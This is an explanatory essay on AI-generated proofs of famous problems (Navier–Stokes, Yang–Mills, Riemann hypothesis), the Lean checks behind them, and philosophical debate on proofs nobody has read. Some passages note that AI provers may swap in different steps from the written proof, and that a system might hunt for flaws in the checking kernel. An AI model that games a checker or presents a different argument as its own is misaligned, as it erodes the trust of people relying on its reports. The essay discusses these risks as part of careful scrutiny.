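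To get C from this, one must also show that no other smooth solution with the same force avoids the blow-up. The paper shows this by proving that any such solution would agree with the constructed one at every time before 1.

Any flow that conserves volume satisfies the Navier–Stokes equations if one defines the force as whatever balances them. The hard part is choosing a flow whose speed becomes infinite while that force remains smooth. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and becomes ever thinner relative to its length. Let τ be the time left before the blow-up, and let h be a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. Apart from constant factors, the core of the vortex has radius τ^(1/2), length τ^(1/2−h) and speed τ^(−1/2−h). Its volume is therefore about τ^(3/2−h), and its energy, which is proportional to volume times speed squared, is about τ^(1/2−3h). As τ goes to zero, the core's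 speed becomes infinite but its energy goes to zero.

The vortex joins calmer fluid in a ring around the core, and the force needed there would also become infinite. The construction adds rapid ripples to the ring, which carry momentum and cancel the part of the force that would become infinite. Most of the paper is about making this cancellation precise enough that the remaining force is smooth.

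### Who has checked the result

OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository with the Lean code, describes the formal theorems as alternatives C and D in the Clay Institute's official description and includes instructions for checking them with comparator. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can check a Lean proof by machine, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics. This is true of the reasoning, but a reader who has not examined the formal statement is still trusting someone else that it matches the official one.

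Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) in late September that independent review was incomplete, and that the remaining work included comparing the Lean statement with the mathematical claim. The first two follow-up papers by other researchers took the construction as given without checking the proof. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) says the problem "may finally have been resolved".

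The Clay Institute has also been careful. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that on 11 September it said the problem "has apparently been settled" and that the evaluation would follow its rules and be deliberately unhurried. It does not appear to have taken a further position since.

Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who has studied the Lean code closely, believes that it accurately reflects a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times. His judgement is more credible because he has also criticised the formalisation. However, his published examples from the Navier–Stokes code all concern intermediate steps and do not include a line-by-line comparison of the final statement with the official one. That comparison would be far easier than refereeing the paper and worth publishing.

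### A formal theorem that was too weak

OpenAI announced a Yang–Mills result in October. On 3 November the physicists on the committee reviewing it reported, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), that they were checking whether the Lean definitions and problem statement matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. A week later they said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they did not claim to fully understand the written proof.

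On 25 November Douglas and colleagues disclosed that OpenAI's formal theorem had at first been "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They concluded that for a problem like this the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The kernel could not have detected the weakness, because a proof of a weaker theorem is still a valid proof.

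Peter Woit, who writes a blog on mathematics and physics, raised a different objection in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the day after the committee released the code. The official description of the problem does not accept "weak-existence" as a solution to the existence part unless further properties of the theory are also proved. Roughly, a weak-existence proof shows that a series of approximations has some limit, but doesn't show enough about what that limit is like. Woit says OpenAI produced exactly this kind of proof.

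Arthur Jaffe, a committee member, helped write the official description, so the committee was well placed to interpret it. But the committee's tests checked whether the constructed theory is Yang–Mills theory, and a theory could pass them without meeting every condition in the description. To settle Woit's objection, people have to agree on what the description requires and then check whether the formal theorem provides it.

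### When the paper and the code prove different things

Even when the final statement is right, the written proof may not be the proof that Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks that people call automatic formalisation:

- **Proving a given statement.** Somebody has already translated the theorem correctly into Lean. An AI system receives a written proof and has to produce a Lean proof of the theorem. It succeeds when Lean accepts the result.
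- **Translating a text.** An AI system has to translate every definition, statement and proof in a paper or book, and keep its meaning.

The first task can succeed even if the written proof is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are non-negative. The factorisation is wrong, since it gives −1 at x = 0 while p(0) is 1, and so is the claim about the factors, since x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The model returned a Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is correct, but Lean's acceptance of that proof does not support the written argument.

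They found two similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work but no error in the paper. The first is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns a smooth function F that repeats in two directions, like a wallpaper pattern, and averages zero. The lemma gives another such function φ whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is F, and it bounds the first m derivatives of φ. In the paper's notation, F is a sum of waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k, and |k| is the size of the pair.

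1. If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, wave k in F has size at most a constant times 1/(1 + |k|)^(m+4).
2. To get the matching wave in φ, one divides by a number that can be as small as a constant times 1/(1 + |k|). This costs one power.
3. Taking m derivatives costs another m powers.
4. The waves that remain have size at most a constant times 1/(1 + |k|)³. In two dimensions the total is finite for any power above 2, so this is enough.

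The Lean lemma requires bounds on m + 5 derivatives of F and ends with a fourth power. It is weaker than the paper's version because it assumes more to reach the same kind of conclusion. The paper's counting looks right, so the mismatch gives no reason to doubt the paper's version. The mismatch doesn't affect the theorem either, because F is smooth and so has derivatives of every order, and Lean has checked that the rest of the formal proof works with the lemmas it uses.

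The second mismatch is in the proof that any other smooth solution must agree with the constructed one. Let w be the difference between the two velocities. To show that w is zero, both proofs bound the effect of the pressure in the outer part of a large region of radius about R. The paper's bound depends on a quantity B_R, which measures the size of w. The Lean version's bound also depends on A_R, which measures how sharply w changes from point to point. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare, and that one cannot use the paper's relation between A_R and B_R to remove A_R.

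The methods also differ. The paper cites a standard theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof uses an easier version of that theorem, which requires an extra derivative. That derivative is where A_R comes from. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment before the blow-up, whereas the paper claims its limit only for almost every moment.

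Bastounis and colleagues explain why such differences arise. An AI system producing a Lean proof uses the written proof as a guide and revises its attempt until Lean accepts it. If a written step is wrong, or just awkward to formalise, the system can replace it with any other valid step. They agree that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. They conclude that the paper needs the same peer review as any other.

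According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. This fits the description in its repository, which mentions formalisations of the paper's "results" but not its arguments. So OpenAI did not strictly claim what Bastounis and colleagues refute. But mathematicians have been trying to follow the paper since September, partly because the Lean check persuaded them that it was worth the effort. If one of them gets stuck at a lemma, the Lean check of the theorem does not show that the lemma is true as written. She has to find the corresponding step in the code, if there is one, and compare the two.

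AI systems can help find such mismatches. When Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra which passages they thought might be wrong, it described each of the two mismatches in just over three minutes. They still had to check its answers by hand, which they call delicate and very time-consuming. Because the prompts pointed to particular passages, the two cases don't show how many mismatches the model would find, or falsely report, in a paper it had to search unaided.

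### Building on a construction nobody has verified

Other mathematicians have already used details of OpenAI's construction. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, ask whether a flow like OpenAI's could blow up with a more restricted kind of force. They consider forces that are real-analytic, which roughly means that the values in any small region determine the values everywhere. A force of zero is an example. The argument has three main steps:

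1. If the force is analytic, so is the velocity at each moment before the blow-up.
2. Near its centre, OpenAI's flow is exactly symmetric about an axis. An analytic flow with that property must be symmetric throughout the surrounding region.
3. A symmetric flow whose speed and derivatives grow no faster than in OpenAI's construction cannot blow up.

It follows that the force in OpenAI's construction cannot be zero throughout the neighbourhood of the blow-up, or analytic there. The difference between statements C and A therefore matters here, because nobody can answer the unforced question by switching off the force near the blow-up and keeping the rest of the design. (Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster claimed a blow-up without any force in November, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports.)

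Constantin and colleagues say they have not verified OpenAI's construction. In an appendix, they list the statements they rely on from OpenAI's paper and use them to derive the properties they need. Lean's check of the final theorem does not establish that those statements are true, because the theorem is only that no suitable smooth solution exists. The symmetry of the core and the rate at which the speed grows appear only in the intermediate steps, where the paper and the code can differ.

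Their general theorem does not depend on any of this. It applies to every flow with the stated properties, and a reader can check its proof in the usual way. If OpenAI's flow lacked one of those properties, only the conclusion about that flow would fail.

### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Translating whole texts has gone badly in at least one large attempt. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations in 500,000 lines of code. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the translations. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in algebraic geometry the system had succeeded with exactly the material already in Mathlib.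 Meta had mostly used other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem", including the halting problem. Their argument starts with an imaginary textbook that gives a polynomial p(n, x₁, …, x_k) with whole-number coefficients and defines N as the smallest n for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The textbook then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is easy, but r exists only if N does. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, for example, then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n, so there is no N.

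Lean can accept a translation of this example anyway. Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so Lean takes N to be 0 and r to be 1, and the identity holds. Bastounis and colleagues say a faithful translator should refuse such a text. A translator that must always either translate faithfully or refuse has to decide for every polynomial whether N exists.

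When k is at least 9, provably no program can decide whether the equation has a solution for every n, even if it could look up the answer to any halting question. Such a program could settle any single n by asking whether a search for a solution ever stops. But there are infinitely many values of n to check, and the program may never reach one without a solution.

One way to compare the difficulty of such problems is to count how many nested limits a procedure must take. The halting problem needs one limit. A procedure can output "runs for ever" and change its output if the program stops, so it eventually settles on the right answer, although nobody may know when it has settled. The question about N needs two. More complicated definitions, which alternate "there is a number" with "for every number", can require any number of limits. A translator that could handle all of them would solve a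 problem that no fixed number of limits can solve, which is precisely what "harder than any computational problem" means.

The proof seems correct, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the slogan. Like Turing's theorem, it rules out any single procedure that works for every input in an infinite family, but implies little about any particular input. For example, one line was enough to show that N does not exist for x₁ + x₂ − n. The official Navier–Stokes problem is a single text of a few pages, and the theorem does not prevent a mathematician from comparing it with a page or two of Lean.

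The theorem also assumes that a translator must decide every case. A translator could instead be allowed to answer "I don't know", ask the author for a proof that N exists, or put the assumption into the translation: "if there is such an n, and N is the smallest, then …". The conditional version is correct whether or not N exists, and a careful referee would probably ask for the same change in the original.

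People often understand a definition without knowing whether anything satisfies it. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A mathematician can translate "the smallest counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is greater than 100" into Lean as a statement about any number that is the smallest counterexample, without settling whether one exists, which is a hard open problem.

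Bastounis and colleagues make a simpler, stronger argument that doesn't depend on the theory of computation. If a text says that there are infinitely many odd numbers, and an AI system writes in Lean that there are infinitely many primes, Lean will accept a proof of the second claim without any warning that the text made a different one. Meta's textbooks had this kind of mismatch, and Lean users found it by reading the statements.

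## The Riemann hypothesis announcement of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website claiming to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. He released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines long, and says he does not yet understand parts of the mathematics. The proof is the hardest test so far of whether people can verify a proof that they could not have found and cannot read.

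### What the hypothesis says

For any number s greater than 1, the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + … has a finite value, which mathematicians call ζ(s), the Riemann zeta function. Leonhard Euler showed in the eighteenth century that multiplying together 1/(1 − 1/p^s) for every prime p gives the same value, so the function contains information about the primes. The function can also be defined for complex numbers s = a + bi, where i² = −1 and a is the real part of s. The sum converges only if a is greater than 1, but there is exactly one way to extend the function to every other complex number except 1 so that it stays differentiable.

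The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It has infinitely many other zeros, the first near 1/2 + 14.13i. Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859 that all these other zeros have real part 1/2.

The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes differs from the expected number. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) gives the example of a standard formula that predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion numbers and is off by 38,262. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the error in the predicted number of primes up to any x above 2,657 is less than √x · ln x / (8π), which is about 1.1 million for a trillion. The limit would also apply to numbers far too large for anyone to count the primes below them.

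Computers had already confirmed that the first 12 trillion or so of these zeros have real part 1/2, but a pattern that holds in every case checked can still fail later. For example, the standard formula for estimating the number of primes up to x gives too high a count for every large x that anyone has tried, yet John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it sometimes gives too low a count. The smallest x for which this happens is probably near 10^316.

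Jeffrey Lagarias found a version of the hypothesis in 2002 that doesn't involve complex numbers. For any positive whole number n, let H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The hypothesis is true exactly when the divisors of every n add up to at most H + e^H · ln H. For example, the divisors of 12 add up to 28, and the limit is about 28.3. A single n whose divisors add up to more than its limit would refute the hypothesis.

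### What Alpöge released

The code came in 14 archives. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that they contain 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, and that the work began in earnest on 6 October and reached its result on 16 November. Alpöge wrote that he had steered the research towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

He published no readable proof. In a footnote he said he had tried to produce one and "hit 250,000+ pages". Several news reports repeated the figure as the length of a draft, but International Business Times reports that it was a joke for which he later apologised, so it should not count as a measurement.

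Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports another footnote, in which he acknowledges that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He took his description of them from a machine-written summary and warns that it "might make zero sense". He refers anyone in doubt to the Lean code.

Anthropic's shares had started trading the day before, and Alpöge called the timing "horrible". A reader who had only his note would have to consider whether the company's interests had influenced it, but someone who checks the formal proof can ignore that question.

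### Who had confirmed it, and when

First-day reports seem to conflict on whether anyone outside Anthropic had confirmed the result. Freedom Bunker wrote that no outside mathematician had vouched for it. HuffPost Greece's *Μαθηματικός έλυσε με το ΑΙ την άλυτη από αιώνες υπόθεση Riemann* reported that several people, including Andrew Sutherland of MIT, had compiled the code without errors. Both reports can be right, because code can compile without errors and still prove something other than the Riemann hypothesis.

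The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the proof in a joint statement on 21 November. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as certifying that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". The Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its library, endorsed the joint statement. Hindustan Times had expected confirmation to take weeks.

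The certification relied on several checks, each of which rules out something different.

| Check | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compile every file | Missing files and ordinary mistakes in the proof | Whether the theorem is the Riemann hypothesis |
| Compare the theorem with Mathlib's statement | A weaker or altered claim | Whether Mathlib's statement is right |
| List the axioms | Unfinished steps and extra assumptions | Theorems added without a proof, and bugs in the kernel |
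| Run an exported copy through other checkers | Hostile code in the source files, and a bug in only one checker | A fault that all the checkers share |
| Have another mathematician repeat the work | A mistake by the first person who ran the checks | Faults in the tools both people used |

### The statement in the library

Dozens of people compiled the library independently and obtained the same proof file, according to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*. A doctored copy or a fault in one person's computer would probably have produced a different file.

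The next step was to find out what the library proves. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe as part of a larger project on such functions. Nobody could have adapted it to suit Alpöge's proof, because it was there first. It is also short enough to show whole:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
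  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean has to give it one, as it does for 3 − 4 in the natural numbers. The statement excludes 1 so that this invented value cannot affect the claim.

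A reader still has to know that `riemannZeta` is the Riemann zeta function. Its definition in Mathlib is complicated, but Mathlib also contains proofs that the function equals 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … when the real part of s is above 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so a reader who accepts these two theorems doesn't need to study the definition.

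Two independent comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's statement exactly, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). HeadTopics reports that Sutherland also looked at whether the proof could be used to prove other statements equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a good test of the definitions, particularly with an equivalent like Lagarias's, which a person can understand without knowing what the zeta function is.

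### Axioms and other checkers

Sutherland found that the library's five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. The proof therefore contains no unfinished steps and does not assume the hypothesis or any other added axiom.

A reader who doubts some of those axioms may still be able to accept the result. Lagarias's version shows that the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a search for a counterexample never ends. As with Fermat's Last Theorem, such a claim is true if a consistent system proves it, so the reader only has to believe that Lean's logic is free of contradictions.

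The remaining risk was a bug in the kernel, so the communities exported the proof to a file that contains no programs and ran several checkers on it. According to HeadTopics, nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and a newer checker called con-leche took just over three. Lean4Lean accepted all 175,187 files, although five of them reached a limit on the number of steps until Sutherland raised it. Raising the limit is harmless, since the limit only stops a check before it finishes.

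*Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a news report, says that on 22 November Lean's official kernel was still rechecking the complete export, and an end-to-end test was also unfinished. By then unwire.hk had reported that the same kernel had accepted every file in the library separately. The recheck of the complete export was therefore an extra precaution, and the certification did not depend on it alone.

According to Mint's account of the joint statement, con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. This is a stronger guarantee than testing can give, though a proof covering all of Lean's logic must rest on some assumption from outside that logic.

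The proof seems very unlikely to be another case like the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which combined a bug in Lean with a different one in nanoda. The developers had repaired both bugs, and a false proof would now have to get past at least five checkers, two of which have correctness proofs. Deliberate exploits also tend to be small, because one contradiction is enough to prove anything, but Alpöge's library contains a vast amount of recognisable number theory. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, after looking at an AI-generated breakdown of the library, wrote that it covers basically everything the subject has produced in fifty years.

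Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also ran the proof through Lean successfully. His replication makes it less likely that Sutherland set up the checks incorrectly. It protects less against a fault in Lean, because both men used the same code and much of the same software. But Rubinstein also began writing an explanation of the argument, which required him to examine the mathematics.

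### Which result people certified

Alpöge claims more than the Riemann hypothesis. In the sum for ζ(s), one can replace the 1s on top of the fractions with certain repeating patterns of numbers, called Dirichlet characters. The pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 gives

1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …

The zeros of this function control how evenly the primes divide between those that leave remainder 1 and those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. The generalised Riemann hypothesis is the corresponding claim about the zeros for every such pattern. An extended version covers an even wider family of functions.

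| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof |
| Generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet characters | Sutherland's checks cover it, but the joint statement certifies only the original hypothesis |
| Extended hypothesis | Alpöge expects it to follow "with more time" |

Comparing the formal statement with the textbook one takes more care for the generalised version. For example, the pattern 1, 0 gives 1 + 1/3^s + 1/5^s + …, which equals (1 − 1/2^s) · ζ(s). The first factor is zero at about s = 9.06i, where the real part is 0. A formal statement that did not exclude such zeros would be false. Sutherland used con-leche to confirm that the library proves the five statements he specified, but a person still has to read those statements.

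Many other theorems depend on the generalised version. Gary Miller showed in 1976 that, if it is true, a fast test can determine with certainty whether a number n is prime. Eric Bach later showed that the test needs only auxiliary numbers up to 2(ln n)², which is about 10.6 million when n has a thousand digits. James McKee of Royal Holloway, quoted in RMF24's *Czy AI pomogła rozwiązać jedną z największych zagadek matematyki?*, said that many results that were conditional on the generalised hypothesis now become theorems. He also said that a proof was no shock, because most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis or at least suspected it was true.

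### A shorter proof and a readable outline

On 25 November a team at Anthropic released a second formal proof of about 76,000 lines, less than half of one per cent of the original's 17 million. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would finish it in under three days, though nobody could follow it at that speed. Sutherland published verification files for this proof too. The shorter proof is further evidence that the result does not depend on some oddity in the original, and people have a realistic chance of studying it.

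By 28 November Rubinstein had released an outline of the shorter proof and a longer guide to the original. The argument is inspired by Sergei Stepanov's new proof, in 1969, of a similar statement in a simpler setting. His method relies on a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude replaced that technique with a chain of m operations called theta lifts, which the proof uses to estimate a certain volume, on a logarithmic scale, in two ways.

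1. Let R measure how far the primes up to about x stray from their expected distribution. The volume is at most M − mR, plus an error, where M is a very large quantity that nobody has to calculate.
2. The volume is also at least M, minus another error. This generalises the fact that a whole number other than 0 has size at least 1.
3. Putting the two estimates together cancels M, so mR can be no larger than the errors combined.
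4. A longer chain multiplies R by more, but part of the error grows with m². The best length is about √x, and it limits R to roughly √x, which is what the Riemann hypothesis requires.

The hard part is proving the first two estimates. Terence Tao's preliminary view is that the proof seems to use the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, a set of conjectures and theorems linking different parts of number theory. Alpöge expects that people can simplify the proof a great deal.

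Nobody appears to have reported an error in either formal proof, and opinion has moved quickly as a result. On the first day, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard wanted to see whether the code would compile, and thought it might take some time to find specialists who could judge the argument. By early December, according to International Business Times, James Maynard of Oxford was treating the problem as solved. He said he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it.

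The Clay Mathematics Institute has been slower, as with Navier–Stokes. Its website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the institute will consider a prize only after at least two years have passed since a solution appeared in a qualifying publication and mathematicians generally accept it. Code on a personal website does not seem to qualify, so the two years may not have begun. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the announcement was of "historic significance" but that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". He has not decided whether Alpöge should receive the prize because he is unsure how to apply the rules, and he has not pointed to any fault in the proof.

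### A rival claim from the same day

HuffPost Greece reports that Alessandro Masullo published his own proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis at the same time, without using AI. Specialists could start reading it at once, but no computer had checked it, so they had to find any bad step themselves. Alpöge's proof, by contrast, had passed every check on its reasoning before anyone could explain it.

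## Whether a proof nobody has read gives knowledge

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis although no person had read it through. Philosophers have argued about whether anyone can know a theorem from a proof nobody has read in full since the late 1970s, after two mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map.

### The four-colour theorem

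The four colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, 124 years after it was posed, with what they call "unprecedented use of computers". Their strategy, which Wilson describes in his history of the problem, starts by assuming that some maps need five colours and taking one with as few countries as possible.

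1. Make a list of arrangements of countries such that this smallest map must contain at least one of them. Mathematicians call such a list unavoidable.
2. Show that each arrangement on the list is reducible, meaning that the smallest map cannot contain it. It follows that there is no such map.

A country with three neighbours is a simple example of a reducible arrangement. If we remove the country and let a neighbour take its land, the new map is smaller, so four colours are enough for it. The three neighbours use at most three of those colours, so we can put the country back and give it one they don't use.

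Every map has a country with at most five neighbours, so in 1879 Alfred Kempe tried to prove the four colour theorem by treating four cases: two, three, four or five neighbours. Only his argument for five neighbours failed. Appel and Haken replaced that case with a long list of larger arrangements. An encyclopedia article, *Four color theorem*, puts the number at 1,834, later reduced to 1,482. Computers spent more than a thousand hours checking that each arrangement was reducible, and other programs on other computers confirmed the result. People checked by hand, in more than 400 pages, that the list was unavoidable.

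Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, recount Appel's memory of an early talk about the proof of the four-color theorem. Listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, and those under forty could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculations were correct. The younger listeners had reason to doubt the hand calculations, since in the 1980s a student, Ulrich Schmidt, found an error in the part checked by hand, which Appel and Haken repaired.

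In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four color theorem in Coq. It covers the whole argument, including the part that Appel and Haken did by hand, and uses a shorter list of 633 arrangements that Neil Robertson and colleagues published in 1997. Anyone who accepts the theorem today can rely on a general proof checker instead of programs written for this one problem, but nobody has proved it without a computer.

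### Tymoczko's argument

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-colour theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. His argument has four steps.

1. A traditional proof is convincing, can be formalised, and is surveyable, which means that a competent person can read it through and follow it as a whole.
2. Nobody can survey the proof of the four-colour theorem, because the computer's part would take more than a lifetime to check by hand.
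3. People believe that the computer did its part correctly because of what experience has taught them about computers and programs.
4. So either mathematicians have not proved the theorem, or they have allowed an experiment to fill a gap in a proof.

Tymoczko accepted the four-colour theorem and concluded that mathematics now had an empirical element. Philosophers had usually held that people know theorems a priori, by reasoning alone. In his view, this theorem would be the first that people know a posteriori, partly by observation, and it would be open to the kinds of error that affect experiments.

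Secco and Pereira point out that Tymoczko uses "survey" both for taking in a whole proof and for checking every step. O. Bradley Bassler later gave these abilities separate names. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can check each step, and globally surveyable if a person can see why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. Appel and Haken's proof is globally surveyable, since anyone who understands the two-part strategy can see why it would work, but it is not locally surveyable. Alpöge's code was neither when he released it, though Michael Rubinstein's outline has since begun to make it globally surveyable.

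### Objections to Tymoczko

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that a proof does not have to be surveyable, and that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. A good mathematician's proof is still a proof in the ordinary sense when a reader cannot follow it, and so is a computer's proof that no mathematician can follow. Whether someone can survey a proof depends on their training, patience and lifespan. Surveyability is also a matter of degree, so there is no length at which a valid argument stops being a proof.

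This is right about the word "proof", but Tymoczko can restate his point in terms of knowledge. A good proof may exist on a disk somewhere, yet he wrote that no mathematician has seen a proof of the theorem, "nor has any seen a proof that it has a proof". They have seen only a computer's report, so they still need a reason to believe it.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed that relying on a computer is partly empirical, but denied that this was new, because calculations by hand also depend on experience. Cole's audience had to believe that his nine rows of multiplication contained no mistakes and that the chalk figures had not changed while they were looking elsewhere. If that makes a theorem empirical, much of mathematics was empirical before computers existed.

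Wong objects to an assumption that Tymoczko shares with Detlefsen and Luker, arguing that experience can enable somebody to follow a proof without being part of what justifies the conclusion. For example, I need working eyes to read Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, but "my eyes are working" is not one of its premises. Wong thinks a computer can play the same enabling role.

One could also argue that someone has surveyed the proof, because a formal check is a kind of survey. The kernel checks every step, and a person can survey the kernel and its rules. Appel made a similar point about his own programs in 1984, calling the proof "easily replicable" because a worried reader could write a program to repeat the calculation. However, a person who reads a program learns only what it will do if the computer runs it correctly, and she has to look at the result to learn what the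 computer actually did.

Tymoczko's best reply to this is a story in his 1979 essay about Simon, a brilliant Martian mathematician who proves many results in the usual way. Later, Simon announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to check, and the other Martians accept them because "Simon says" so. Tymoczko argues that "the computer says" is the same kind of reason. We may have much better evidence that computers are reliable than the Martians have for Simon, but it is still evidence about the source of a claim.

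The comparison with Simon is very close for an AI model that announces a theorem without a proof, but less close for a formal proof. Simon's colleagues have nothing to examine, whereas someone with the proof file can inspect any line and run the whole file through a checker that the proof's author has never seen. Tymoczko seems right that this leaves her relying partly on evidence about machines, though Detlefsen and Luker also seem right that mathematicians were already relying on evidence of that general kind.

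### What the belief rests on

Suppose Ruth receives two proofs from an AI system. One is a manuscript in ordinary mathematical language that nobody has checked. The other is a formal proof of a statement she wrote herself, and a kernel has accepted it. Several accounts could explain why she might be justified in believing the theorems.

**The machine is an instrument.** We trust a thermometer because we know how often thermometers are wrong. For the manuscript, Ruth could look up the system's record. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems in First Proof's third batch. Those ten were not a random sample of the problems she cares about, and an open problem may well be harder than one that somebody has already solved. Even if they had been a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 35% to 93%. For the formal proof, she needs the kernel's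 error rate, which nobody has measured. Decades of use suggest that it is very low for honest mistakes. But unlike the weather a thermometer measures, an AI system can look for flaws in the instrument, so the kernel's past record may not predict how often it will wrongly accept the system's proofs.

Most people believe most theorems on the word of others. In *the four color theorem* (2009), for example, the computer scientist Richard Lipton tends to believe that Appel and Haken's proof is correct, but has no first-hand knowledge of it. He knows Appel's son, and he likes the way Haken shares credit with earlier mathematicians.

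John Hardwig argued in 1985 that experts also depend on one another in this way. His main example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work. He concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. To rely on an expert, one needs to believe that the expert is competent, careful and honest. Ruth has little reason to believe this of the system that wrote her manuscript, particularly if its developers trained it to produce answers that people approve of. If Andrew Sutherland tells her that a kernel accepted a proof, she is relying on a person with a reputation, and others can repeat the check.

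Tyler Burge went further in 1998, arguing that people can have a priori knowledge from a computer's output without first collecting evidence that computers are reliable. His argument starts from memory. Halfway through a long proof, a mathematician uses a lemma she remembers proving earlier. She does not first test her memory, and "my memory is reliable" is not a step in the proof. Burge says she is entitled to rely on memory unless she has a reason to doubt it. *Burge on our privileged access to the external world* explains that a person can have such an entitlement even if she cannot state the norms behind it. Burge thinks we can be entitled to rely on a computer in the same way.

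The entitlement is plausible for Appel and Haken's programs and for a kernel, because they carry out steps that a person understands and could take herself. At any moment, one could say which line the kernel is on and which rule it is applying. Nobody can yet give a similar account of how a language model arrives at a proof. Ruth also has many reasons to doubt an unchecked manuscript, and on Burge's account a reason to doubt removes the entitlement. The bugs of July 2026 removed it for the affected versions of Lean until the developers fixed the bugs.

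**A separate check would have rejected a bad proof.** On this account, Ruth does not need to trust the prover. The checkers in the earlier example accept every correct proof and about one wrong proof in 10,000.

| Prover's record | Chance that a proof is wrong if nobody checks it | Chance that an accepted proof is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right nine times in ten | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 90,000 |
| Right one time in ten | 9 in 10 | About 1 in 1,100 |

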